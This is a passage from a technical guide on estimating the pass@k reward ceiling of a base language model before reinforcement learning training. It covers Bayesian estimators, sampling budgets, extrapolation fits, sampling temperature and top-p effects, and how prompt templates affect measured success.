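A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, a distribution that describes what p might be before any sampling, and updates it with the results. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, use a uniform prior, under which every p from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. After c successes in n rollouts, the average of the updated distribution is (c + 1)/(n + 2), which can be written as a. The estimate of pass@1 is the average of a over prompts, and its standard deviation is

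(1/m) × square root of [sum over prompts of a(1 − a)/(n + 3)]

This never falls to zero, and it holds for any number of prompts and rollouts. Hariri and colleagues propose it as a replacement for pass@k when ranking models. They ranked 11 models on four sets of competition problems with up to 80 tries per question. On HMMT'25, their ranking settled after about 44 tries on average and the pass@k rankings after about 70. On the two AIME sets, the pass@k rankings often failed to settle at all. But the ranking they treated as correct was based on average accuracy, so the comparison favours their measure. It shows that pass@1 needs fewer tries to rank models, but estimating a ceiling requires pass@k. They also state that the variance of pass@k has no closed form, though the sum given by Milletarì and Kundu is a closed form for a single prompt.

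The approach extends to pass@k by drawing a value of p for each prompt from its updated distribution, computing 1 − (1 − p)^k, averaging over the prompts, and repeating this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the averages is a credible interval for the ceiling of a fully sampled training set. Each round of draws also gives a whole pass@k curve, so the same procedure can produce a simultaneous band.

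A uniform prior can make the estimated ceiling much too high. Under this prior, a prompt with no successes in n rollouts gets an expected pass@k of k/(n + k + 1), which is 33% for n = 512 and k = 256. In the example with 30 problems, a team that saw no success on the 20 hard ones would put the ceiling at about 56%, when the true value is 36.7%. The estimate is too high because a uniform prior gives the same weight to a success rate of 0.5 as to one of 0.0005, which is unrealistic for hard training prompts. Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, instead estimate the prior from the results on all the prompts, so each prompt's estimate also uses information from the others. This matters most when rollouts are few or k is larger than n.

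### A worked budget

Suppose a team has a training set of 1,000 prompts and wants to estimate pass@256 with a 95% margin of error of two percentage points. It chose k = 256 to match the number of rollouts the training run will sample per prompt.

If the team samples every prompt, only W contributes to the margin. In the worst case, n = 512 rollouts per prompt gives a margin of ±2.01 points, and about 520 brings it just below two. If 512 is close enough, the estimate takes 512,000 rollouts. The training run will sample 256,000, so measuring the ceiling this way takes twice as much text generation as the run, although the run also needs compute for gradient updates.

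The number of tokens depends on how long the base model's rollouts are. Yang reports that on 1,000 mathematics prompts, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, hit the token limit in 30.6% of rollouts with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 15.5% with 16,000 and 5.6% with 32,000. These shares imply an average length of between about 4,700 and 13,200 tokens under the 32,000-token limit, so 512,000 rollouts would take between 2.4 and 6.8 billion tokens. An 8,000-token limit would keep the total to at most 4.2 billion, but nearly a third of the rollouts would be truncated.

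The prompts add very little to the cost, because a server can process each one once and reuse the stored result. Wang and colleagues price a reused prompt token at one eightieth as much as a generated token. At 200 tokens per prompt, reading the prompts for all 512,000 rollouts would cost about as much as generating 1.3 million tokens, which is less than 0.1% of the total.

Few training sets are as noisy as the worst case. The table applies the earlier mix of prompts to several designs:

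| Prompts sampled | Prompts in training set | n | Total rollouts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 256 | 256,000 | ±1.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 512 | 512,000 | ±0.8 points |
| 1,000 | far more | 512 | 512,000 | ±2.8 points |
| 1,980 | far more | 512 | 1,014,000 | ±2.0 points |
| 2,240 | far more | 256 | 573,000 | ±2.0 points |

With this mix, 256 rollouts for each of the 1,000 prompts would meet the target with half the compute, but the team couldn't confirm this because it would have no unbiased estimate of the sampling variance. A pilot of 100 random prompts at n = 512 takes 51,200 rollouts and gives a rough value for W, which the team can use to choose n before sampling the full set. It should then draw fresh rollouts, so that the results used to choose n don't also enter the ceiling. If the training set is far larger than the team can sample, the design in the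 table that uses the least compute keeps n at k and adds prompts.

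## Predicting pass@k beyond the number of samples drawn

A training run may sample each prompt more times than a team's compute budget allows beforehand. If the run will draw 1,024 rollouts per prompt, estimating its ceiling directly as pass@1024 for 1,000 prompts takes more than a million rollouts, because the unbiased estimator needs at least k samples per prompt. A team that has drawn only 256 per prompt can try to predict pass@1024 instead, but any such prediction depends on an assumption about the prompts that the base model almost never solves.

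### Why the hardest prompts decide the answer

If a model solves a prompt with probability p = 0.01 per sample, the chance that 1,024 samples all fail is about 1 in 30,000. If p = 0.0001, the chance is 90%. The prompts still unsolved at k = 1,024 are therefore almost all ones with p near or below 1/1,024, and whether an easier prompt has a p of 0.25 or 0.75 makes no difference to pass@1,024.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues formalize this as a theorem in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. If the density of prompts near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the unsolved share falls in proportion to k^(−b) at large k, even though each prompt's chance of failure falls exponentially. The converse also holds under mild conditions. Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts* that this decline can be slow, since halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times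 as many tries, or 32 times as many for b = 0.2.

### What zero successes can tell

Suppose the base model fails a prompt n times out of n. The largest p that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

or roughly 3/n. For n = 256 it is about 1.2%, and a prompt with that p would have a pass@1024 of 0.99999. But p may also be zero, in which case pass@1024 is zero too. For that one prompt, 256 failures say almost nothing about pass@1024.

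A whole set of prompts says somewhat more. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, derive limits from the unsolved share alone. If z is 1 − pass@n, then for any k above n

1 − z ≤ pass@k ≤ 1 − z^(k/n)

Pass@k is at its lower limit if the extra samples solve no new prompts, and at its upper limit if every prompt has the same success probability p. If 30% of prompts are unsolved after 256 samples (z = 0.3, n = 256), pass@1024 lies between 70% and 99.2%. If z is estimated from 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, sampling error widens the range to about 67% to 99.5%. The numbers of prompts with one success, two successes and so on can narrow this range, and the better prediction methods use them.

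### Fitting a power law to the curve

The simplest method uses only the average pass@k curve. A researcher estimates pass@k for every k up to n, assumes that −log(pass@k) equals a × k^(−b), and finds a and b by fitting a straight line on logarithmic axes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists four faults in this approach.

The regression violates two assumptions of ordinary least squares. The first is that data points are independent, but the estimates at different k come from the same rollouts. On a prompt with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at every other k. The second is that all points are equally noisy, but for a prompt with p = 0.002 and 256 rollouts, the standard error is 0.3 percentage points at k = 1 and 49 percentage points at k = 256.

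The remaining faults concern the power law itself, which some curves don't follow. When researchers repeatedly tried to make Llama 3 8B answer harmful requests, they succeeded on every prompt within the budget, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the curve down. Where a power law holds, it may hold only at large k. For example, if the unsolved share is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1, a straight line on log-log axes through its values at k = 1 and k = 16 predicts that 0.3% of prompts remain unsolved at k = 1,024, but the true figure is 2.6%.

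### Fitting the distribution of success probabilities

The other methods estimate how p varies between prompts and calculate pass@k from that. The two main ones use a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1). A small α means that many prompts have p close to zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues fit this distribution to the observed success rates c/n, with an extra parameter for the highest p. The true p of a prompt with no successes could be anywhere in a range that n rollouts can't resolve, so the method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into bins and chooses the distribution that best fits the number of prompts in each. The lowest bin holds the prompts with no successes, and the fit uses only their number. On synthetic data that followed a known power law, this discretized fit recovered the exponent b with about a tenth of the relative error of the straight-line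 fit.

An accurate exponent doesn't guarantee an accurate pass@k. Kazdan and colleagues found that the binned fit puts too much weight near zero, even when the true distribution is uniform, and so predicts too low a pass@k. A reward ceiling based on that prediction would also be too low and would cause false alarms. The binning also treats the observed success rate c/n as the true rate p, although a prompt with p = 0.005 has a 28% chance of no successes in 256 rollouts.

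Their own method drops the bins and fits the counts directly. If p follows a beta distribution, the chance of c successes in n rollouts is

C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. This is the beta-binomial distribution. Multiplying these chances over all prompts gives the likelihood, and a numerical search finds the α and β that maximize it. The predicted pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over the fitted distribution, which works out as

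1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

With α = 0.2 and β = 1, for instance, pass@1 is 16.7%, pass@256 is 69.7% and pass@1024 is 77.0%. Prompts with no successes need no special treatment. But a beta distribution cannot give a positive share of prompts a success probability of exactly zero, so the predicted curve always approaches 100% as k grows.

### Sending rollouts to the hardest prompts

Since easy prompts say little about pass@k at large k, Kazdan and colleagues also change how the rollouts are shared out. Their dynamic sampling algorithm repeats these steps until the budget runs out:

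1. Find the prompts with the fewest successes so far.
2. Among those, keep the ones with the fewest attempts, and pick one at random.
3. Draw one rollout for it and record the result.

Suppose 99 of 100 prompts have a success probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and the last has one of 0.0001. With a budget of 10,000 rollouts, equal sampling gives the hard prompt 100. Dynamic sampling uses about 550 rollouts in total to solve the other 99 prompts once each, then samples the hard prompt until it succeeds or the budget runs out. If most prompts are hard, the two schemes divide the budget in nearly the same way, so dynamic sampling helps little.

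The number of rollouts on each prompt now depends on the results, which would bias the subset formula for pass@k. The beta-binomial fit doesn't have this problem, because the sampling rule multiplies the likelihood by a factor that doesn't involve α or β. A team that also wants a direct estimate needs a separate set with the same number of rollouts on every prompt.

The rule only approximates the best allocation. Kazdan and colleagues show that, for a simple plug-in estimator, the ideal number of rollouts for a prompt is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2k−1). Like the sampling noise, this number is largest at p = 1/(2k), and it is zero for an impossible prompt. Dynamic sampling can't distinguish an impossible prompt from a very hard one, so once every solvable prompt has a success, it gives all remaining rollouts to the impossible ones.

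### How accurate the predictions are

To test the methods, Kazdan and colleagues used existing records of 10,000 attempts at each of roughly 100 to 200 problems. The problems came from Code Contests (competitive programming), MATH (school competition mathematics) and AdvBench (harmful requests that a model should refuse). They computed the true pass@k for k up to 1,000 from all 10,000 attempts per problem. They gave each method only a small part of this data, such as 10,000 attempts in total across a set, or about 78 per problem for a set of 128.

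The beta-binomial fit with dynamic sampling came closest to the true pass@k across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods'. The discretized fit consistently came out too low at large k. The regression often predicted pass rates above 100%, but the comparison may be unfair to it because the equation Kazdan and colleagues give models pass@k itself as a power of k, which can exceed 1, instead of using the form with −log(pass@k), which cannot. They also say that on the real data they could not easily separate the benefit of dynamic sampling from that of the fit.

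They report exact errors for one synthetic test, with 64 problems, 256 rollouts in total and k = 1,000. The table gives mean squared errors and, in brackets, their square roots in percentage points.

| Method | Equal sampling | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Discretized beta | 0.030204 (17.4) | 0.002609 (5.1) |
| Beta-binomial | 0.000017 (0.4) | 0.000006 (0.2) |

An error of 0.4 points from four rollouts per problem is remarkably small, but the test favors the method. The success probabilities were drawn from a uniform distribution, which is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the fitted model could match the true distribution exactly.

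Singh and Singh tested the beta-binomial model on real distributions from four 10,000-rollout records of the same kind. They calculated the counts that unlimited prompts would produce at n = 64, which removes sampling noise and leaves only the error from the assumed shape. At k = 1,000 the model predicted 91.3% for Llama-3-8B on MATH, against a reference value of 93.4%. For Llama-3-70B it predicted 95.7% against 97.0% on MATH, and 27.7% against 31.9% on CodeContests. On GSM8K it understated the unsolved share by a factor of more than 85, but that share was only 0.2%. The resulting errors in the reward ceiling range from 0.2 to about 4 points, and the three larger ones make the ceiling too low.

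### A test from 256 rollouts to 4,096

Yang tested predictions over a longer range, using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and five models trained from it, four with GRPO and one with supervised fine-tuning. Yang drew 256 rollouts per model on each of 3,000 problems and fitted the joint distribution of success probabilities before and after training, using a flexible grid instead of a beta distribution. Yang recorded the predictions before sampling any further, then drew 4,096 fresh rollouts per model on the 700 problems that at least one model had solved 8 or fewer times in 256. The other 2,300 were so easy that treating them as solved added an error below 0.002 points.

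The fits were used to predict the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's. The predictions were reasonably accurate close to k = 256. They put the point where the GRPO models fall behind the base model at k = 196 to 321, compared with 178 to 234 by direct measurement. At k = 4,096, the predictions were too imprecise to show which model was ahead. Their 90% intervals were about 6 points wide, roughly ten times the measured differences, and two of the five predictions had the wrong sign. The fit predicted a 1.2-point lead for one GRPO model that was measured 0.3 points behind the base model, and a 0.3-point deficit for the fine-tuned model, which was measured 0.8 points ahead.

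All 45 measured differences fell inside their intervals, and no point prediction at k = 4,096 missed by more than about 1.5 points. An error of that size would be tolerable for many ceilings, but an error common to both models cancels in a difference, so the predicted ceiling itself could be off by more.

### The same counts with different ceilings

More prompts would not have solved Yang's problem. The counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n, by the same polynomial argument that rules out an unbiased estimator for k above n. *Binomial Mixture Model With U-shape Constraint* (2021) traces this result to a 1963 paper by Henry Teicher. Pass@k also depends on the averages of higher powers up to p^k, which can differ between two sets of prompts even when all the lower averages match.

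Two sets of prompts show this exactly for n = 3. In set A, half the prompts have p = 0.1 and half have p = 0.3. In set B, one eighth of the prompts have p = 0, three quarters have p = 0.2, and one eighth have p = 0.4. In both sets, three rollouts are expected to produce no successes on 53.6% of prompts, one on 34.2%, two on 10.8% and three on 1.4%. A researcher who draws three rollouts per prompt therefore cannot tell the sets apart, however many prompts they sample. Yet pass@64 is 99.9% for A and 87.5% for B.

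With more rollouts, the counts can differ in principle but still be too similar to tell apart. Take 1,000 prompts, of which the base model reliably solves 800. The other 200 might all have p = 0.0005, or 100 might be impossible and 100 have p = 0.001:

| | All 200 at p = 0.0005 | 100 impossible, 100 at p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected with 0 successes in 256 | 176.0 | 177.4 |
| Expected with 1 success | 22.5 | 19.8 |
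| Expected with 2 or more | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Pass@256 | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| Pass@1024 | 88.0% | 86.4% |
| Pass@4096 | 97.4% | 89.8% |

Chance alone could easily make the counts differ by two or three prompts. The ceilings differ by less than two points at four times n, but by almost eight at sixteen times n.

Singh and Singh calculated the full range of pass@1000 values that agree with a given set of counts, again assuming unlimited prompts:

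| Model and problems | Pass@1000 from 10,000 rollouts | Range at n = 16 | Range at n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 93.3% | 83.2–99.9% | 93.2–93.4% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 96.9% | 92.5–100.0% | 96.8–96.9% |
| Llama-3-70B, GSM8K | 99.8% | 99.5–99.8% | 99.8% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 28.7% | 22.5–49.7% | 28.7% |

The ranges at n = 64 are surprisingly narrow, but they assume that we know exactly the counts that unlimited prompts would give. With 100 to 150 real prompts, sampling noise in the counts widens the ranges considerably. Even 10,000 rollouts can't prove that a prompt is impossible, so the p assigned to prompts with no successes is a matter of convention. On CodeContests, 87 of 140 problems had no successes. Treating their p as zero gives the 28.7% in the table, while the small positive values used in the beta-binomial comparison give 31.9%.

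### When an extrapolated ceiling is usable

The share of prompts with no successes limits how wrong an extrapolation can be. If the base model has solved 99% of the training prompts at least once, the ceiling at any larger k is between about 99% and 100%, so there is no need to fit a distribution. If 30% remain unsolved, the prediction depends heavily on the assumed distribution. In that case, predicting to two or four times n is defensible if an error of a few points would not change the decision, but predicting to sixteen times n is not.

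A team can check the method on its own data by fitting it to the first 64 rollouts of each prompt, predicting pass@256, and comparing the prediction with the direct estimate. This tests a fourfold extrapolation, like the one from 256 to 1,024, but an accurate prediction of pass@256 does not guarantee an accurate prediction of pass@1,024, where rarer solutions matter.

When the answer matters, a team should sample directly at the k in question, and Yang's two-stage design does this with fewer rollouts. Drawing 256 rollouts on each of 3,000 problems, then 4,096 fresh ones on each of the hardest 700, takes 3.6 million rollouts per model, compared with 12.3 million for sampling every problem 4,096 times.

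Singh and Singh recommend separately reporting the direct estimate for k up to n, the range of values compatible with the counts, and any statistical model's forecast with its record on held-out data. For a base model that left 30% of prompts unsolved after 256 rollouts, a report might give a measured pass@256 of 70%, limits of 70% and 99% for pass@1024 before sampling error, and a beta-binomial forecast of 77%. It should also give the number of prompts with no successes, so that readers can see how much the forecast depends on them.

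## How sampling temperature changes the estimate

Pass@k depends on both the model and how its output is sampled. Changing the temperature or top-p changes the model's chance of success on each prompt, so the same base model can have quite different reward ceilings.

### What temperature does

At each step, a language model gives every token a score, called a logit. The sampler divides the logits by the temperature T and applies softmax to turn them into probabilities. This is the same as raising each token's probability at T = 1 to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature above 1 shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones, and a temperature below 1 does the reverse. At T = 0, the model always picks the most likely token.

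Suppose a model writes 11-token answers, choosing each token from A, B, C and D with probabilities of 85%, 9%, 5% and 1% at T = 1. An easy prompt needs A at all 11 steps. A hard prompt needs C at one particular step and A at the other ten.

| | T = 0.6 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | 96.8% | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Token B | 2.3% | 9.0% | 15.7% |
| Token C | 0.9% | 5.0% | 10.6% |
| Token D | 0.06% | 1.0% | 3.6% |
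| Success probability, easy prompt | 69.8% | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| Success probability, hard prompt | 0.62% | 0.98% | 0.30% |
| Pass@1, both prompts | 35.2% | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| Pass@256, both prompts | 89.9% | 96.0% | 76.7% |

The lowest temperature gives the best pass@1 because nearly all of pass@1 comes from the easy prompt. With 256 tries, the model almost certainly solves the easy prompt at any of these temperatures, so the average depends on the hard prompt, which the model solves most often at T = 1. At T = 1.5, token C is even more likely, but the model picks A at all ten other steps only 3% of the time, so it solves each prompt less often. Real rollouts can run to thousands of tokens, so even a small chance of an incoherent token at each step can ruin most of them.

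### Why the best temperature usually rises with k

Chen and colleagues reported in 2021 that the best sampling temperature rises with k. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attributed the increase to the more varied samples produced at higher temperatures, which help because only one of the k samples has to be correct.

*When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?* (Jeong, 2026) shows that this explanation is incomplete. On a single prompt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with p, so the temperature with the highest p is best at every k. The best temperature can change with k only when pass@k is averaged over prompts. A small change in p changes a prompt's pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much, and at large k this factor is close to zero for all but the hardest prompts.

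Jeong proves that the best temperature cannot fall as k grows if two conditions hold. Raising the temperature must help low-success prompts proportionally more than others (or hurt them less), and pass@k must have a single peak as temperature varies. Neither condition is guaranteed. In one constructed example, a higher temperature helps four fifths of the prompts and badly hurts the rest, and the best temperature falls from 1 at k = 1 to 0.72 at k = 3, approaching 0.42 as k grows.

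In real models, the best sampling temperature tends to be higher for harder questions, but not always. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, sampled four models at 16 to 38 temperatures, typically with 1,500 rollouts per question at each temperature. Nearly every question had a single best temperature, with success falling on either side of it. On MATH-500, excluding questions whose best temperature was near T = 0, the average best temperature rose from 0.74 on the easiest questions to 0.90 on the hardest for GPT-OSS 20B and from 0.61 to 0.85 for Qwen3-0.6B, but fell from 1.14 to 0.99 for Qwen3-8B.

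### How much coverage depends on temperature

The temperature at which incoherence outweighs exploration and pass@k starts to fall varies widely. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) found that T = 0.8 already reduced the pass@100 of a 2.7-billion-parameter model. *DOCE* (2024) drew 50 rollouts per problem from CodeLlama-7B-Instruct. The share of problems with at least one success peaked between T = 1.6 and 1.8 on basic programming tasks and between 1.2 and 1.4 on harder ones. A team therefore can't copy the best temperature from another model or dataset.

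*On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) measured four Qwen3 models at temperatures from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, with 1,024 rollouts per question at each temperature above zero. The table compares coverage at T = 0.6 with the share of questions the model solved at any temperature.

| Model | AIME 2025, T = 0.6 | AIME 2025, any T | LiveCodeBench, T = 0.6 | LiveCodeBench, any T |
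|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20.0% | 36.7% | 25.7% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.7% | 50.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0% | 73.3% | 36.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 66.7% | 32.6% | 40.0% |

Pooling rollouts across temperatures gave an average gain of 7.3 points across five benchmarks, but the pooled figures use 12 times as many rollouts as the single-temperature figures. To separate the effect of temperature from that of the extra rollouts, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe drew 13,312 rollouts per question from Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025 at a single temperature. The extra rollouts produced some new correct answers, but GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning and classified them as guesses. Spreading rollouts across temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems.

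The evidence is weak for the paper's stronger claim that some questions are solvable only at particular temperatures. In its main example, the model solved a problem twice in 1,024 tries at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. If the success probability were 2/1,024 at both temperatures, all 1,024 tries would still fail 13% of the time.

The effect looks smaller when the numbers of rollouts are equal. Orly and colleagues calculated the best way to divide k tries among temperatures, for k up to 1,024. This beat each fixed temperature by about 10% at some values of k, but had only a modest advantage over a single temperature tuned to k. However, they left out questions whose success probability stayed below 0.001 at every temperature, and those questions matter for a ceiling at k = 1,024.

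Very high temperatures are a poor way to gain coverage at moderate k. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested T = 1.3 and T = 1.6 against a method that varies the first token of the reasoning. The high temperatures generally reduced pass@1 and coverage at small k. At k = 64, they only occasionally matched or slightly beat the other method.

### Why top-p changes what pass@k means

Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.95. It sets the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity, so their probability is exactly zero. *DoubtLess* (2026) notes that samplers apply temperature first, then top-k (which keeps a fixed number of tokens), then top-p, and that Qwen3's recommended settings for reasoning are temperature 0.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95. The order matters because a low temperature concentrates probability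 on a few tokens, so top-p then removes more of the others.

In the toy example at T = 0.6, token A has a probability of 96.8%, so a top-p threshold of 0.95 removes B, C and D. The model then always solves the easy prompt and never solves the hard one, so its average pass@k over the two prompts is 50% at every k, compared with a pass@256 of 89.9% without top-p. At T = 1, A and B together have a probability of only 94%, so the threshold removes only D. Pass@256 rises slightly, from 96.0% to 97.0%, because the model no longer samples D.

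*The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) describes the excluded tokens as unreachable. Other rules listed in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) also make tokens unreachable, such as min-p, which drops tokens far less likely than the top one. A prompt becomes unsolvable only if every accepted output contains an excluded token. This should be less common in practice than in the example, because most problems have many correct solutions.

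As k grows, coverage under top-p sampling approaches the share of prompts with at least one solution that top-p sampling can produce. That share may be well below the near-100% limit of full sampling. A training run that samples without top-p can honestly solve prompts outside that share, so a ceiling measured with top-p may be too low, and increasing k won't correct it.

### The training setting or the best setting

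Researchers often measure coverage at one setting and train at another. Yue and colleagues measured it at T = 0.6 with top-p 0.95 but sampled their training rollouts at T = 1.0. Yang used the same measurement settings to retest published comparisons. Comparisons between base and trained models are still fair in this respect, because both models had the same settings. But training reward comes from rollouts at the training temperature, so a team that compares it with a ceiling measured at T = 0.6 is comparing results from two different samplers.

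The team should estimate the main ceiling using the training temperature and top-p. Setting k to the number of rollouts per prompt makes sense only if the pass@k samples and the training rollouts come from the same sampler. Pass@k at that setting estimates the share of prompts for which exploration will find a correct answer.

The argument for using the best temperature is that a model may be able to solve problems it rarely solves at the training temperature. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B-Preview, a version trained by reinforcement learning, on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. At a single temperature, the base model never fully caught up with the trained one as k rose. When they pooled its results across temperatures from 0 to 1.4, both models had solved 27 problems. Pooling also adds rollouts, so temperature may not explain the whole change, but the result weakens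 the case that training gave the model new abilities.

The training setting is also misleading when it makes the base model incoherent. Yue and colleagues found that their base model's performance dropped above T = 1.0, while the trained model's stayed fairly stable. Training usually makes a model's output less random, much as a lower temperature would. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the trained model needed T = 0.9 to be as random as the base model at T = 0.6. In the toy example, a run that starts at T = 1.5 has a ceiling of 76.7% at k = 256. Sharpening the model's output to its T = 1 distribution would alone raise that to 96.0%. A team that trains at a high temperature should therefore also measure the base model at lower ones. If the reward passes the main ceiling but not the broader one, new ability isn't needed to explain it, though reward hacking is still possible.

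### Choosing a temperature without raising the ceiling

To find the best temperature, a team might measure pass@k at several temperatures and report the highest result. Chen and colleagues found their best temperatures this way, by taking the upper edge of the measured curves. The highest result is biased upward as an estimate of coverage at the best temperature, because each result includes random error and the error in the highest one is likely to be positive.

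Suppose the true coverage is the same at five temperatures, and the five estimates have independent, roughly normal errors. The highest estimate is then 1.16 standard errors too high on average. With a margin of ±0.8 points, as in the earlier example of a fully sampled training set, the bias is about half a point. With a margin of ±7.9 points, which Fang and colleagues gave as the worst case for 30 AIME problems, the bias is 4.7 points.

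Choosing the best temperature separately for each prompt is far worse. If p is 1/512 at all five temperatures, the true pass@256 is 39%. With 256 rollouts at each temperature, the chance of at least one success is 92%, which is pass@1280, but the team would have labelled it pass@256.

One remedy is to choose the temperature on one set of rollouts and estimate coverage on another. The second estimate is unbiased for the chosen temperature. It may fall below the coverage at the best temperature if the first set leads to the wrong choice, but luck in the first set can't inflate it. The first set need not be large or perfectly representative. When Orly and colleagues chose temperatures on question sets with a heavily distorted mix of difficulties, about 90% of the choices reduced performance on the original mix by less than 10%.

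The other remedy is to fix a mixture in advance, such as half of the k tries at T = 0.6 and half at T = 1.0. If k_j of the tries use temperature j, where the verifier accepted c_j of n_j rollouts, the unbiased estimate for a prompt is

1 − product over temperatures of C(n_j − c_j, k_j)/C(n_j, k_j)

Rollouts at different temperatures are independent, so the expected value of the product of the estimated failure probabilities is the product of their expected values. With 256 rollouts at each of two temperatures and 128 tries from each, a prompt with one success at each temperature has an estimated 0.5 probability of failing every try at that temperature. Its estimated probability of at least one success across both is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75.

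To see what a mixture can gain, take a training set with four equally common kinds of prompt:

| Kind of prompt | p at T = 0.6 | p at T = 1.0 | 256 tries at 0.6 | 256 tries at 1.0 | 128 tries at each | 256 tries at each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.7 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Better at 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 92.4% | 22.6% | 75.7% | 94.1% |
| Better at 1.0 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 12.0% | 92.4% | 74.1% | 93.3% |
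| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coverage | | | 51.1% | 53.7% | 62.5% | 71.8% |

With the same 256 tries, the mixture's coverage is about 9 points higher than that of the better single temperature. Coverage in the last column is another 9 points higher only because it uses twice as many tries, so it is a ceiling for k = 512.

Jeong gives an exact test for whether some mixture of two temperatures beats using either alone. It does if and only if moving one of the k tries to the other temperature raises coverage, both when all k start at the first temperature and when all k start at the second. The gain in this example is large because the success probabilities differ by factors of 10 and 20. In the simplest case that Orly and colleagues analyse, splitting the tries between two temperatures helps only if each prompt's success probability at its own best temperature is more than twice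 its success probability at a compromise temperature. They found that spreading tries evenly across temperatures did slightly worse than using a single well-tuned temperature, but never much worse, because some tries always used a suitable temperature.

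## How prompts, answer formats and token limits change the estimate

A base model can find the right answer and still earn no reward. The verifier searches each rollout for an answer in an expected place, often inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, and compares it with the reference answer. A correct rollout can fail this check for several reasons:

- The training prompt may wrap the question in a chat template, a fixed layout of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. A pretrained network unfamiliar with that layout may continue the question instead of answering it.
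- The model may state its answer in an ordinary sentence and omit the box.
- It may answer correctly and keep writing, for example by inventing a second question. A verifier that reads the last box then finds the answer to the wrong question.
- It may reach the token limit before it gives an answer.

Failures caused by the prompt, answer format or token limit lower the measured success probability, which makes the estimated ceiling too low. Reinforcement learning can correct these failures quickly because the same changes in behavior earn reward on every prompt. The reward may then rise above the estimated ceiling even though the model has neither learned new mathematics nor exploited flaws in the reward.

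Sampling more answers partly makes up for the correct ones that the verifier can't read. Suppose it can read only a fraction f of the model's correct answers, whatever the prompt. The success probability then falls from p to fp, and when p is small, k tries succeed about as often as fk tries would if every answer were readable. At f = 5%, a measured pass@256 is close to the pass@13 of a model that always formats its answers properly. A prompt with p = 0.01 has a 12% chance of at least one accepted rollout in 256 tries, compared with 92% if every answer were readable. Prompts that the model solves half the time are almost unaffected.

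### Templates and worked examples

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave six base models 500 questions from the MATH training set and used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each response answered the question or just continued the text. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with the template used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which asks for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The Qwen2.5 models answered most often when given the question without a template, and in that case they answered every time.

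Liu and colleagues then scored two of the Qwen models on five mathematics benchmarks, with one try per problem at temperature zero and a limit of 3,000 tokens. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Four worked examples | 19.7% | 23.8% |
| Qwen template | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| Question alone | 33.1% | 38.2% |

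They suspect that Qwen's pretraining data contained questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why the bare question works best. The result does not carry over to other models. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of the six when given the question alone. Even for one model, the best prompt can depend on the problems. On MATH500, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 50.4% with worked examples and 33.0% with the Qwen template, but on AIME 2024 it scored zero with worked examples and 20.0% with the template.

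Reinforcement learning on the 1.5-billion-parameter model largely removed these differences, bringing accuracy to about 40% with all three templates (R1, Qwen and none) when the question set was suitable. Accuracy with the R1 template rose by about 32 points, but about 25 of those only restored the accuracy the model already had without a template. With the Qwen template, training on grade-school problems alone nearly doubled accuracy on the much harder test problems. Such easy problems are unlikely to have taught the model that much new mathematics, so most of the gain probably came from ability it already had.

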